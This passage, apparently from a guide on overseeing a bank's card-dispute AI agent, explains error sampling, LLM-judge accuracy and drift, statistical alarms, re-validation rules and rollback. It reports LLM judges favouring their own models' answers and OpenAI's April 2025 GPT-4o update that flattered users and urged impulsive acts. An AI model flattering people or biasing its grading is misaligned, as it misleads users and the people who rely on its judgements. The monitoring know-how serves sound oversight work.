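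To correct for this, the bank weights each sampled case by the number of cases it represents. Each subscription dispute in the sample stands for 1,000/250 = 4 cases, and each of the others for 9,000/250 = 36. The estimated number of errors is 28 × 4 + 3 × 36 = 220, or 2.2% of the week's cases.

How much to oversample depends on whether the bank wants to find errors or to measure their rate. The table assumes true error rates of 11% for subscriptions and 1% for the rest.

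| Subscriptions read | Others read | Errors found, on average | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (as in a random sample) | 450 | 10 | ±1.2 |
| 130 | 370 | 18 | ±1.1 |
| 250 | 250 | 30 | ±1.2 |
| 400 | 100 | 45 | ±1.8 |

Reading 400 subscription disputes finds the most errors but gives the worst estimate, because the bank learns very little about the other 9,000 cases. Drawing about a quarter of the sample from subscription disputes gives the best estimate, and 500 cases chosen this way give about the same precision as 670 chosen at random.

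The bank has to record each case's chance of being selected for review, and every case needs a chance above zero. If investigators read only the cases that a detector flagged, no weighting can recover the error rate among the rest.

### When experts disagree

These calculations treat the investigator's decision as ground truth, but investigators also make mistakes. Suppose an investigator catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly marks 1% of good decisions as errors. If the true error rate is 2%, the investigator will report 0.9 × 2% + 1% × 98%, or about 2.8%. When errors are this rare, wrongly marking even a small share of good decisions raises the reported rate substantially.

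Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had finance and law experts grade answers to professional questions against detailed criteria, and two experts agreed with a kappa of only 0.59. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, kappa between experts was 0.80 on one criterion and 0.40 on another, so disagreement depends heavily on the question. Investigators will probably agree more often on whether a dispute arrived within 90 days than on whether a reply misled the customer.

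The bank can have two investigators read some of the same cases separately and a third settle the differences. The investigators should decide before seeing any automated verdict, since people tend to defer to machines. Hiring cheaper readers may not help. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two LLM judges agreed with experts much more than crowd workers did on three of four criteria.

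### How well LLM judges agree with experts

Good LLM judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The judges in PRBench had a kappa of 0.54 to 0.61 with the experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas had a correlation of 0.59 with experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. But experts disagree so much that matching them is a low standard for a judge used to measure an error rate of 2%.

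Raw agreement can be even more misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 that reported how often the judge agreed with experts, the median was 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

At the dispute desk, a judge that approved every case would agree with perfect investigators 98% of the time and find no errors. A more useful judge might flag 80% of serious errors (its sensitivity) and pass 97% of good decisions (its specificity), yet it would agree with the investigators slightly less often, 96.7% of the time. The bank therefore needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

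An LLM judge's sensitivity and specificity vary widely between tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. Judging an agent's whole run seems harder. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), LLM judges assessed 292 web-agent runs and recognised only 35–65% of those that experts considered successful. If the bank's judge missed good decisions at that rate, it would wrongly flag thousands of them every week.

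A judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a refund desk with 100 correct runs and 300 that each contained one planted fault. One judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so in these cases its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it caught all the faults of these four kinds and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

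Even so, 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 2% of real cases contained a serious error, only about a third of the judge's flags would be right. The judge also missed most invented promises. It always flagged one of four planted sentences but flagged the other three only once in 42 attempts. A judge like this might therefore miss the agent's promise of a refund within five days.

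### Judges that favour their relatives

If the bank's agent and judge come from the same company, the judge may be too lenient. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, differences in answer quality can't explain the gap.

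The preference also extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no judge graded its own answers, but answers still received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same model family than from other judges. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict in 55% of pairs. The study used fairly old open models.

In both studies, judges compared answers, whereas the bank's judge passes or fails one case at a time, so its bias may be larger or smaller. It still makes sense to choose a judge from another company and measure its sensitivity on the agent's own mistakes.

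### Judges that change

A provider can update the judge's model just as it can update the agent's. Suppose an update lowers the judge's specificity from 97% to 95%, while its sensitivity stays at 80% and the agent's error rate stays at 2%. The share of flagged cases rises from 4.5% to 6.5%, and the agent appears to have become much worse.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models grade the same student essays. All five model version changes made the grades harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found no consistent direction in these changes, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. A new Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor, and a new Mistral model gave 93% of research proposals the same score while still writing a different explanation for each.

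The remedy depends on how the new judge differs from the old one. If it is only harsher, the bank can recalibrate the scores. If it ranks cases differently, the bank has to grade the old cases again before comparing periods. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the bank should not use it. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls before switching judges to tell these problems apart.

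To detect an unannounced change in the judge, the bank can keep a fixed set of disputes, with the agent's original replies and the investigators' decisions, and have the judge grade them regularly. The agent's current behavior can't affect these old cases, so a change in their grades must come from the judge or from chance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used this method to identify a real version change in all 60 test runs and never attributed the change to the system under test.

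In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes. The bank would need a larger set because its judge only passes or fails each case. A fall in specificity from 97% to 95% adds only about ten flags among 500 good decisions.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If the bank knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true error rate from the share of cases flagged. The judge flags some real errors and some good decisions:

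flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use with imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flagged 6% of this week's cases. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 97%, the estimated error rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or 3.9%, which is above the 3% tolerance. If the specificity is really 95%, the estimate is 0.01 ÷ 0.75, or 1.3%, well below the tolerance. The same flag rate could therefore justify suspending the agent or leaving it running, depending on the judge's specificity.

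Telling a specificity of 95% from one of 97% takes many labelled cases. Suppose the judge passes 194 of 200 decisions that investigators consider good. Its measured specificity is 97%, but the Wilson interval runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. Across that range, the corrected error rate goes from zero to 5.9%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that allows for all three sources of uncertainty. With s for sensitivity, c for specificity, f for the flagged rate and r for the corrected rate, it is:

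√[f(1 − f)/n + r² s(1 − s)/a + (1 − r)² c(1 − c)/b] ÷ (s + c − 1)

Here n is the number of cases the judge graded, and a and b are the numbers of known errors and known good decisions used to test the judge. With n = 10,000, a = 100 and b = 400, the estimate of 3.9% has a margin of about 2.2 points. Nearly all of this comes from uncertainty about specificity, so the bank should spend most of its labels on good decisions. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples.)

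This bank's investigators would do better to ignore the judge and count the errors in a random sample. At a true error rate of 2%, the judge-corrected estimate has about 2.7 times the variance of a simple count that uses the same number of labels, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of cases. The corrected estimate compares more favorably when the judge is more accurate or errors are more common.

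The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where they didn't. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers from one model but only 1.09 for answers from another, where a sum of 1 means the judge is no better than chance. Reusing one model's figures for another can reverse which model appears better. The bank should therefore test the judge again whenever it changes the agent's model.

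The formula can't correct for a judge whose verdicts never reach the dashboard. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that a company's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations with its food-ordering agent, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had often detected problems, but the gate was triggered only by crashes and fixed rules. With no flags and an assumed specificity of 97%, the formula gives an error rate of −3.9%, which shows only that the assumption is wrong.

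### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the investigators' decisions as the main estimate and the judge's verdicts to adjust it. The bank doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the calculation, which for the bank works as follows:

1. Have the judge grade all 10,000 cases.
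2. Draw 500 of them at random and have investigators decide each one without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Calculate the investigators' error rate in the sample (E), the judge's flagged rate in the sample (F), and its flagged rate in the other 9,500 cases (G).
4. Choose a weight λ, which sets how much influence the judge has.
5. Calculate E + λ(G − F).

Suppose the investigators find 10 errors in the 500 sampled cases, so E is 2%. The judge flagged eight of these errors and 20 of the 490 good decisions, so F is 28/500, or 5.6%. It flagged 570 of the other 9,500 cases, so G is 6%. The judge flagged a slightly smaller share of cases in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly fewer errors than usual.

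The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 2% + 0.4%, or 2.4%. This is a poor choice here because most of the judge's flags are false, and it makes the margin of error 1.9 points, compared with 1.2 if the bank ignored the judge. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the variance. With B for the share of the sample that both the investigators and the judge marked as errors (8/500, or 1.6%), it is:

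λ = (9,500/10,000) × (B − E × F) ÷ [F(1 − F)] = 0.27

The estimate becomes 2% + 0.27 × 0.4%, or 2.1%. Its variance is:

[E(1 − E) − 2λ(B − E × F) + λ²F(1 − F)] ÷ 500 + λ²F(1 − F) ÷ 9,500

The square root is 0.56 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.1. The 95% interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.2%. These limits are approximate because the sample contains only ten errors.

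*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. The bank can therefore use a λ calculated from earlier weeks, and a poor judge will only make the estimate less precise. However, *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that with few labels, PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone unless the judge's verdicts correlate well enough with them.

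*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that using a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the bank's example the square is 0.21, so the bank would need about 395 labels instead of 500. The bank gained slightly more without a judge, by filling a quarter of its sample with subscription disputes. It can combine the two methods by running the calculation separately for each type of dispute and weighting the results by each type's share of all cases. Fewer false flags would reduce the number of labels much further. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would cut it by nearly half.

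Chen and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases under study. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labels come from a period with a different error rate, while the correction still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The bank is looking for changes in the error rate, so it should label new cases every week and not reuse those from the agent's approval.

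## When should a signal force re-validation?

With a trigger, the bank decides in advance to re-validate the agent on a set date, after a known change or when a measurement crosses a threshold. Without one, staff must decide what to do each time they see a signal such as an estimated error rate of 2.6% or a sudden rise in retries. They will be tempted to wait another week, because the alternative may be taking thousands of cases back from the agent.

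### Dates, known changes and thresholds

The bank might re-validate the agent every twelve months, whatever the signals show. The date is arbitrary, but a schedule is the only trigger that works when no metric has moved and nobody has noticed a change. It gives someone a reason to check, for example, whether the agent's promise of a refund within five days matches the policy. The right interval depends on how much harm the agent can do and how fast its surroundings change, and the bank's supervisor may also have views on it.

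When the bank knows about a change, such as a new model or a new tool, it can test the agent before any customer is affected. But the agent's owner has to hear about the change, which did not happen when the transaction lookup switched from pounds to pence.

Re-validating when the error count crosses a threshold can catch changes that nobody announced, but only after some customers have received wrong decisions. A badly chosen threshold will either miss real problems or raise so many false alarms that the real problems are overlooked.

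### How much to re-test after a change

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it (such as tools, data sources and instructions), the safeguards, and the organisation, including who oversees the system. The last layer is easy to forget because no software changes. For the dispute agent, reasonable minimum requirements might be:

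| Change | Minimum re-testing |
|---|---|
| New wording for the greeting | Fixed test set |
| New instruction on when to ask for a receipt | Fixed test set with several runs per case, plus new cases that depend on the instruction |
| Time limit cut from 120 days to 90 | Corrected test set, with cases just inside and outside the new limit, and a check that the agent no longer retrieves the old policy |
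| New format from the transaction lookup | Fixed test set with live tool calls, plus a check of amounts and dates in recent traces |
| Subscription disputes reach 20% of cases | New error estimate for each type of dispute, and a test set with the new mix |
| New version of the same provider's model | Fixed test set, the cases hidden from developers, and a random sample of real cases decided by investigators; new tests of the LLM judge and of stated confidence |
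| Staff stop approving refusals before they go out | Re-validation of refusals, including how the bank will now catch wrong ones |
| Model from another provider | Full validation |
| Power to issue refunds without approval | Full validation |
| Use for loan complaints | Full validation |

Even a change as small as a new greeting triggers a run of the fixed test set, because small edits can do unexpected harm, as Anthropic's instruction to keep replies short did. But 300 test cases are too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from 3%, so a new model also needs to be tested on a larger sample of real cases.

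Narayanan and Nagaraj (July 2026) propose stricter rules for a financial institution's agents in *Recursive Governance*. They count any edit to an agent's standing instructions as a model change that requires validation. Software compares a fingerprint of the instructions in use with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ, which is a good way to find unrecorded edits. They would also suspend an agent as soon as its provider changes the underlying model, with no exceptions for agents in the top two of their three risk tiers.

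Under that second rule, the provider would decide when the dispute desk's 10,000 cases a week go back to staff. If the provider sells dated snapshots of the model, the bank would do better to use one and test the next version alongside it before switching.

### Changes approved in advance

Makers of AI medical devices have a similar problem because they want to update their software often, but in the United States a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA therefore lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assess their effects. If the FDA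 authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action.

The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance recommends that a manufacturer's change plan cover a limited number of specific, testable changes, with pass marks set in advance. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and doesn't release the change. The plan should also state what prompts retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, observed drift or a date.

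One hypothetical example is software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. A retrained version that achieves this can go straight into use. But if retraining also lets the software predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, a new application is required because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

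The FDA also recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest modified version, which prevents a gradual decline. If the bank accepted any update that was at most 0.4 percentage points worse than the one before, three updates could each pass and together take the agent from 2% to 3.2%.

The bank could write a similar plan for moving to the provider's next snapshot. Validators would approve the tests and pass marks once, and the agent's owner could then switch whenever a new snapshot passed. Any change outside the plan, such as a new tool, would go back to the validators.

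### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act legally requires re-validation after some changes, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, they need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance, much as in the FDA's plans.

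The threshold is not entirely clear, because the definition covers changes that affect compliance, while Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines.

Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. The vendor then replaces the underlying model, which significantly changes the software's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates. In another version, the retailer uses the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for its shortlist, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. A customer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

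Because so much depends on what the provider foresaw, a provider can reduce later assessments by defining the first one broadly. A plan that merely said "we may update the model" would foresee almost everything and test nothing. The FDA's insistence on specific changes with pass marks is a better safeguard. (Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series supported by members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the line falls.)

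The definition also fits chains of systems badly. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set its alarms on the ward. The supplier recalibrates the first system as planned, making it more accurate, but the ward system may now perform worse because it was designed around the old scores. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The dispute agent would have the same problem if it read a fraud score that another team had recalibrated, so the bank's list of known changes should cover changes to every system the agent takes information from.

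A card-dispute agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but an agent that decided who could borrow would be. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including employment and essential services, has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research expects the amended Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its *AI Act* (2025) page, updated in October 2026.

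Both regimes mainly concern changes to the system itself. A streaming company's price rise doesn't change the system, but it could push the agent's error rate past its tolerance, so the bank still needs thresholds.

### Forty metrics and a false alarm every third day

Suppose the bank's dashboard tracks 40 metrics, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on any day. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

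1 − 0.99^40 = 33%

That means false alarms on about 121 days a year. If the agent also has four real faults a year, and each causes an alarm on one day, only about 3% of alarm days involve a real fault, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Real metrics are correlated. An outage in the transaction lookup raises retries, step counts and costs together, so false alarms tend to cluster on fewer days, though the average is still 0.4 a day.

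The simplest correction divides the acceptable daily false-alarm rate equally among the metrics. With 40 metrics, a limit of 0.025% for each keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 1% a day, so false alarms occur on fewer than four days a year. This also makes the alarms less sensitive. For a normally distributed metric, the limit moves from 2.6 standard deviations to 3.7, so a change has to be about 40% larger to reach it.

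Another option is to require the same metric to cross its 1% limit on two consecutive days. This delays every real alarm by at least a day. If days are independent, it cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 0.4% a day across all 40 metrics, but days often aren't independent, since a busy Monday may be followed by a busy Tuesday.

Most of the 40 metrics need not be triggers. Staff can use step counts and reply lengths to find the cause of a problem they have already detected by other means. The bank can reserve compulsory responses for a few measures closely tied to harm, such as false claims of filing, results on the fixed test set and the error count in the weekly random sample.

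### Two rules for the weekly error count

Investigators review 500 random cases a week. At the approved rate of 2%, they find 10 serious errors in an average week, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 3.13. Control charts, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, typically have limits three standard deviations from the average. Here the upper limit is 10 + 3 × 3.13 = 19.4, so the bank acts when investigators find 20 or more errors.

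If the true error rate is still 2%, the chance of finding at least 20 errors in a week is 0.31%, which gives one false alarm about every 320 weeks, or six years. If the rate rises to 3%, investigators find 15 errors in an average week, and the chance of finding at least 20 is 12.1%. An alarm then takes 1/0.121, or 8.2 weeks, on average, and about one time in ten it takes more than 18 weeks.

The chart is slow because it judges each week separately. Counts of 16, 17 and 18 in consecutive weeks would be strong evidence of a problem, but none of them reaches 20. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward:

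S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the week's error count, and k is an allowance that the bank subtracts each week. To distinguish 2% from 3%, the best allowance is the count that the two rates explain equally well:

k = 500 × ln(0.98/0.97) ÷ ln[(0.03 × 0.98)/(0.02 × 0.97)] ≈ 12.3

The sum starts at zero and can't go below it. The bank acts when S exceeds 12, as in week 5 of this example:

| Week | Errors (x) | x − 12.3 | S |
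|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 16 | +3.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 11 | −1.3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 17 | +4.7 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 18 | +5.7 | 14.5 |

At 3%, the average wait is about five weeks. The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, although its advantage disappears if the error rate jumps a long way at once. (The CUSUM figures are approximate and assume that S starts at zero.)

| | Three-standard-deviation limit | CUSUM |
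|---|---|---|
| Time between false alarms at 2% | 320 weeks (6 years) | About 740 weeks (14 years) |
| Average wait at 3% | 8.2 weeks | About 5.2 weeks |
| Extra serious errors before the alarm, at 3% | About 820 | About 520 |
| Average wait at 5% | 1.1 weeks | About 1.5 weeks |

The bank can use both rules on the same counts, with the limit of 20 for sudden failures and the CUSUM for smaller, lasting ones. Together they would raise a false alarm at most about once every four years.

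An alarm from either rule is evidence that the rate has risen above 2%, but not proof that it has passed the 3% tolerance. At a rate of 2.5%, for instance, the CUSUM would still raise an alarm after about 18 weeks on average.

The calculations also assume that errors are independent and that the bank measured its baseline the same way it measures current errors. If one merchant's broken receipts cause a dozen errors in the same week, the count will vary more than the formula predicts. If investigators' mistakes raise the reported rate to 2.8% when the true rate is 2%, the CUSUM will typically raise a false alarm within two months. To avoid this, the bank can have the same investigators review cases from the approval period under the same instructions, then set k from the rate they report.

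### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

After the bank switches models, it will want to know quickly whether the new one is worse. But if it runs an ordinary significance test every week on all the cases reviewed so far, and stops when a result is significant at the 5% level, its overall false-alarm rate will exceed 5%, because each extra test is another chance for a false alarm. For normally distributed data, ten equally spaced checks raise the rate to about 19% and fifty raise it to about 32%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is eventually certain.

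Another kind of test allows the bank to look after every case. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each serious error multiplies the score by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, because an error is 1.5 times as likely at a 3% rate as at 2%. Each case without a serious error multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or 0.9898. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is:

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.9898 = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. So if the bank acts when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often or however long it checks. If the true rate is 3%, the score takes an average of about 1,440 cases to reach 20, or just under three weeks of reviews.

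Inverting the multipliers gives a test for clearing a new model. Each serious error multiplies the score by 2/3, and each other case multiplies it by 1.0103. If the true rate of serious errors is 3%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate is 2%, the score reaches 20 after about 1,540 cases on average. The bank could make 20 the pass mark for every new snapshot.

The first score is less useful for a model that gets worse later. After 20 good weeks, it has typically shrunk to below one hundred-millionth. If the error rate then rose to 3%, the score would need about 20 more weeks to reach 20.

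The CUSUM solves this problem with almost the same calculation. The logarithm of the score changes by about 0.416 × (x − 12.3) each week. S is that logarithm divided by 0.416 and kept from falling below zero, so past good weeks can't cancel new evidence of harm. But the CUSUM lacks the score's lifetime guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. The score suits a question with a starting date, such as whether June's new model is acceptable, while the CUSUM suits a change that could happen in any week.

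### Soft flags, hard flags and blocked agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj combine thresholds with automatic responses. They measure drift in the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. For an agent in the highest risk tier, the baseline is the average embedding vector of the reasoning from at least 500 approved runs. The drift score compares the direction of this average with the direction of the average from the latest 100 runs, and is zero when the two directions match.

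A score above the threshold raises a soft flag, and the agent keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. A score more than 1.5 times the threshold raises a hard flag, which takes the agent out of service until it passes a full validation. A soft flag becomes a hard one if nobody resolves it within two days for the highest risk tier, five for the middle tier or fourteen for the lowest.

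This division is sensible because asking someone to read traces is much less disruptive than stopping the agent. The short deadline could cause trouble, though. If no reviewer works at weekends, a false soft flag on a Friday evening might stop an important agent on Sunday.

When an agent fails, the system also blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. In the main example, a trade-execution agent fails its test. The system blocks six dependent agents, including some with other suppliers that are still healthy, and leaves the remaining ten running. This rule contains the failure, but it stops agents that occasionally take an optional detail from the failed agent as well as those that can't work without it. A bank might prefer to register which inputs are essential and let agents continue without the others.

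The most useful finding concerns the threshold. A common way to set one is to split the 500 approved runs into two halves, measure the distance between their averages, and repeat this with different splits. That shows how much two averages of 250 runs differ by chance. In use, however, the monitor compares an average of 500 runs with an average of only 100, which is much noisier. The expected distances are in proportion to:

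- 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves
- 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the monitor

So a healthy agent's score is typically 50% higher than expected from the split. Each list in the simulation has 128 numbers, so chance moves the score only about 13% above or below its average. A 50% gap therefore puts nearly every healthy agent over the threshold. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that a threshold intended to flag 5% of healthy agents in the highest tier flagged about 90% of them.

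They fix this by imitating the real comparison. They draw samples of 500 and 100 runs from the approved set, with replacement, and measure the distance between the two samples' averages. They repeat this 1,000 times and set the threshold at the level that only 5% of the distances exceed. The dispute desk could make the same mistake with letters if it set a limit using samples of 5,000 and then monitored with samples of 500.

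The inventory of 17 agents is simulated, with random vectors in place of reasoning from a language model. With the corrected threshold, the monitor hard-flagged all seven drifting agents and none of the ten healthy ones. But the simulated drift was large, with scores between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect real drift. The problem with mismatched samples comes from the arithmetic and would occur with real agents too. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that real runs may vary more from week to week than their method assumes, which would bring back some false alarms. They add that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

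### After the alarm

The time allowed for a decision should depend on the harm done by waiting. At an error rate of 3% instead of 2%, the dispute agent makes about 14 extra serious errors a day. At 12%, it makes about 143. A gradual rise can wait a few days for a careful decision, but a sudden failure can't. The bank's plan might look like this:

| Alarm | Who decides | Time limit | The agent meanwhile |
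|---|---|---|---|
| Replies claim filings that the disputes database doesn't contain | Manager on duty | One hour | Stops closing cases; staff check its filings |
| The provider's model has changed without notice | Agent's owner | Same day | Continues while the fixed test set runs |
| 20 or more serious errors in the weekly sample | Head of disputes and a validator | Two working days | Staff approve refusals of subscription disputes |
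| CUSUM above 12 | Head of disputes and a validator | Five working days | Continues, with a larger weekly sample |
| A shift in the mix of disputes, measured by PSI | Analyst | One week | Continues |

If nobody decides in time, the agent should automatically move to a more restricted state. Otherwise a missed message has the same effect as a decision to carry on. The bank also has to name a deputy for each decision and set limits that match the hours people work.

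Fully pausing the agent is the safest response only if somebody else can do the work. The bank gets 10,000 disputes a week and its investigators can read 500, so a full pause would soon create a long queue, and the delay would harm some customers. The bank should calculate beforehand how many cases its staff can take over and for how long.

Restricting the agent often prevents much of the harm with less disruption. Most of the agent's serious errors are wrongful refusals. Approving all 3,000 refusals a week would be too much work for staff, but they might manage the refusals of subscription disputes, where errors are most common. The agent could continue to file other disputes as usual.

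Rolling back means returning to the last approved version. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria and a plan for this. A rollback works well when an edited instruction caused the problem, because the bank still has the old one. It may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model, and it can't undo a change in customers or the law. It can also restore old faults. For example, restoring a version approved in February along with its policy documents would bring back the 120-day limit. The bank should therefore run the current test set on the restored version before using it.

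While the agent is restricted or rolled back, staff should check the measurement before they look for a fault in the agent. A new investigator, an update to the LLM judge or a mistake in drawing the sample can raise the reported error rate. If the measurement is sound, staff may find the cause in the traces and the record of recent changes, and the table of changes then sets out the minimum re-testing needed. If the cause remains unknown, the bank has no basis for testing only part of the agent, so it should run a full validation.

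The agent returns to normal service when it passes those tests, and the bank should reset S to zero only then. The bank should keep the approved 2% as its baseline, because raising it to the recent 3% would stop the alarm without fixing the problem.

Staff may want to dismiss an alarm when they can't find a cause, and how reasonable that is depends on the rule that raised it. With forty loosely set metrics, most alarms are false. The CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 14 years, so if the agent gets worse about once a year, roughly 14 in 15 of the CUSUM's alarms are real.

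## What does a dashboard miss?

Triggers and control charts work only on what somebody has decided to measure, so every metric on a dashboard can be within its limits while customers suffer a harm that none of them covers. A well-documented example is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025, which flattered its users.

### An update that scored well

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

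OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline evaluations (sets of test questions) generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release check measured sycophancy, so they had no figure to set against the good results. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

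The A/B test was a poor way to find this fault because people often like flattery, and a metric can't reveal a fault that raises it. The update's training had also used a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

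*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company. Users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI chose. OpenAI states that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem.

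OpenAI watched the new version over the weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the restored version, from March, was also too sycophantic. The company kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

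One case can't show how often such unease is justified, and OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates also felt wrong to some testers but turned out to be harmless. If testers object to most updates, letting them block releases would stop many good ones. A bank could learn how often its own reviewers' doubts are justified by recording them before each change to the agent and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

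### Harms without a metric

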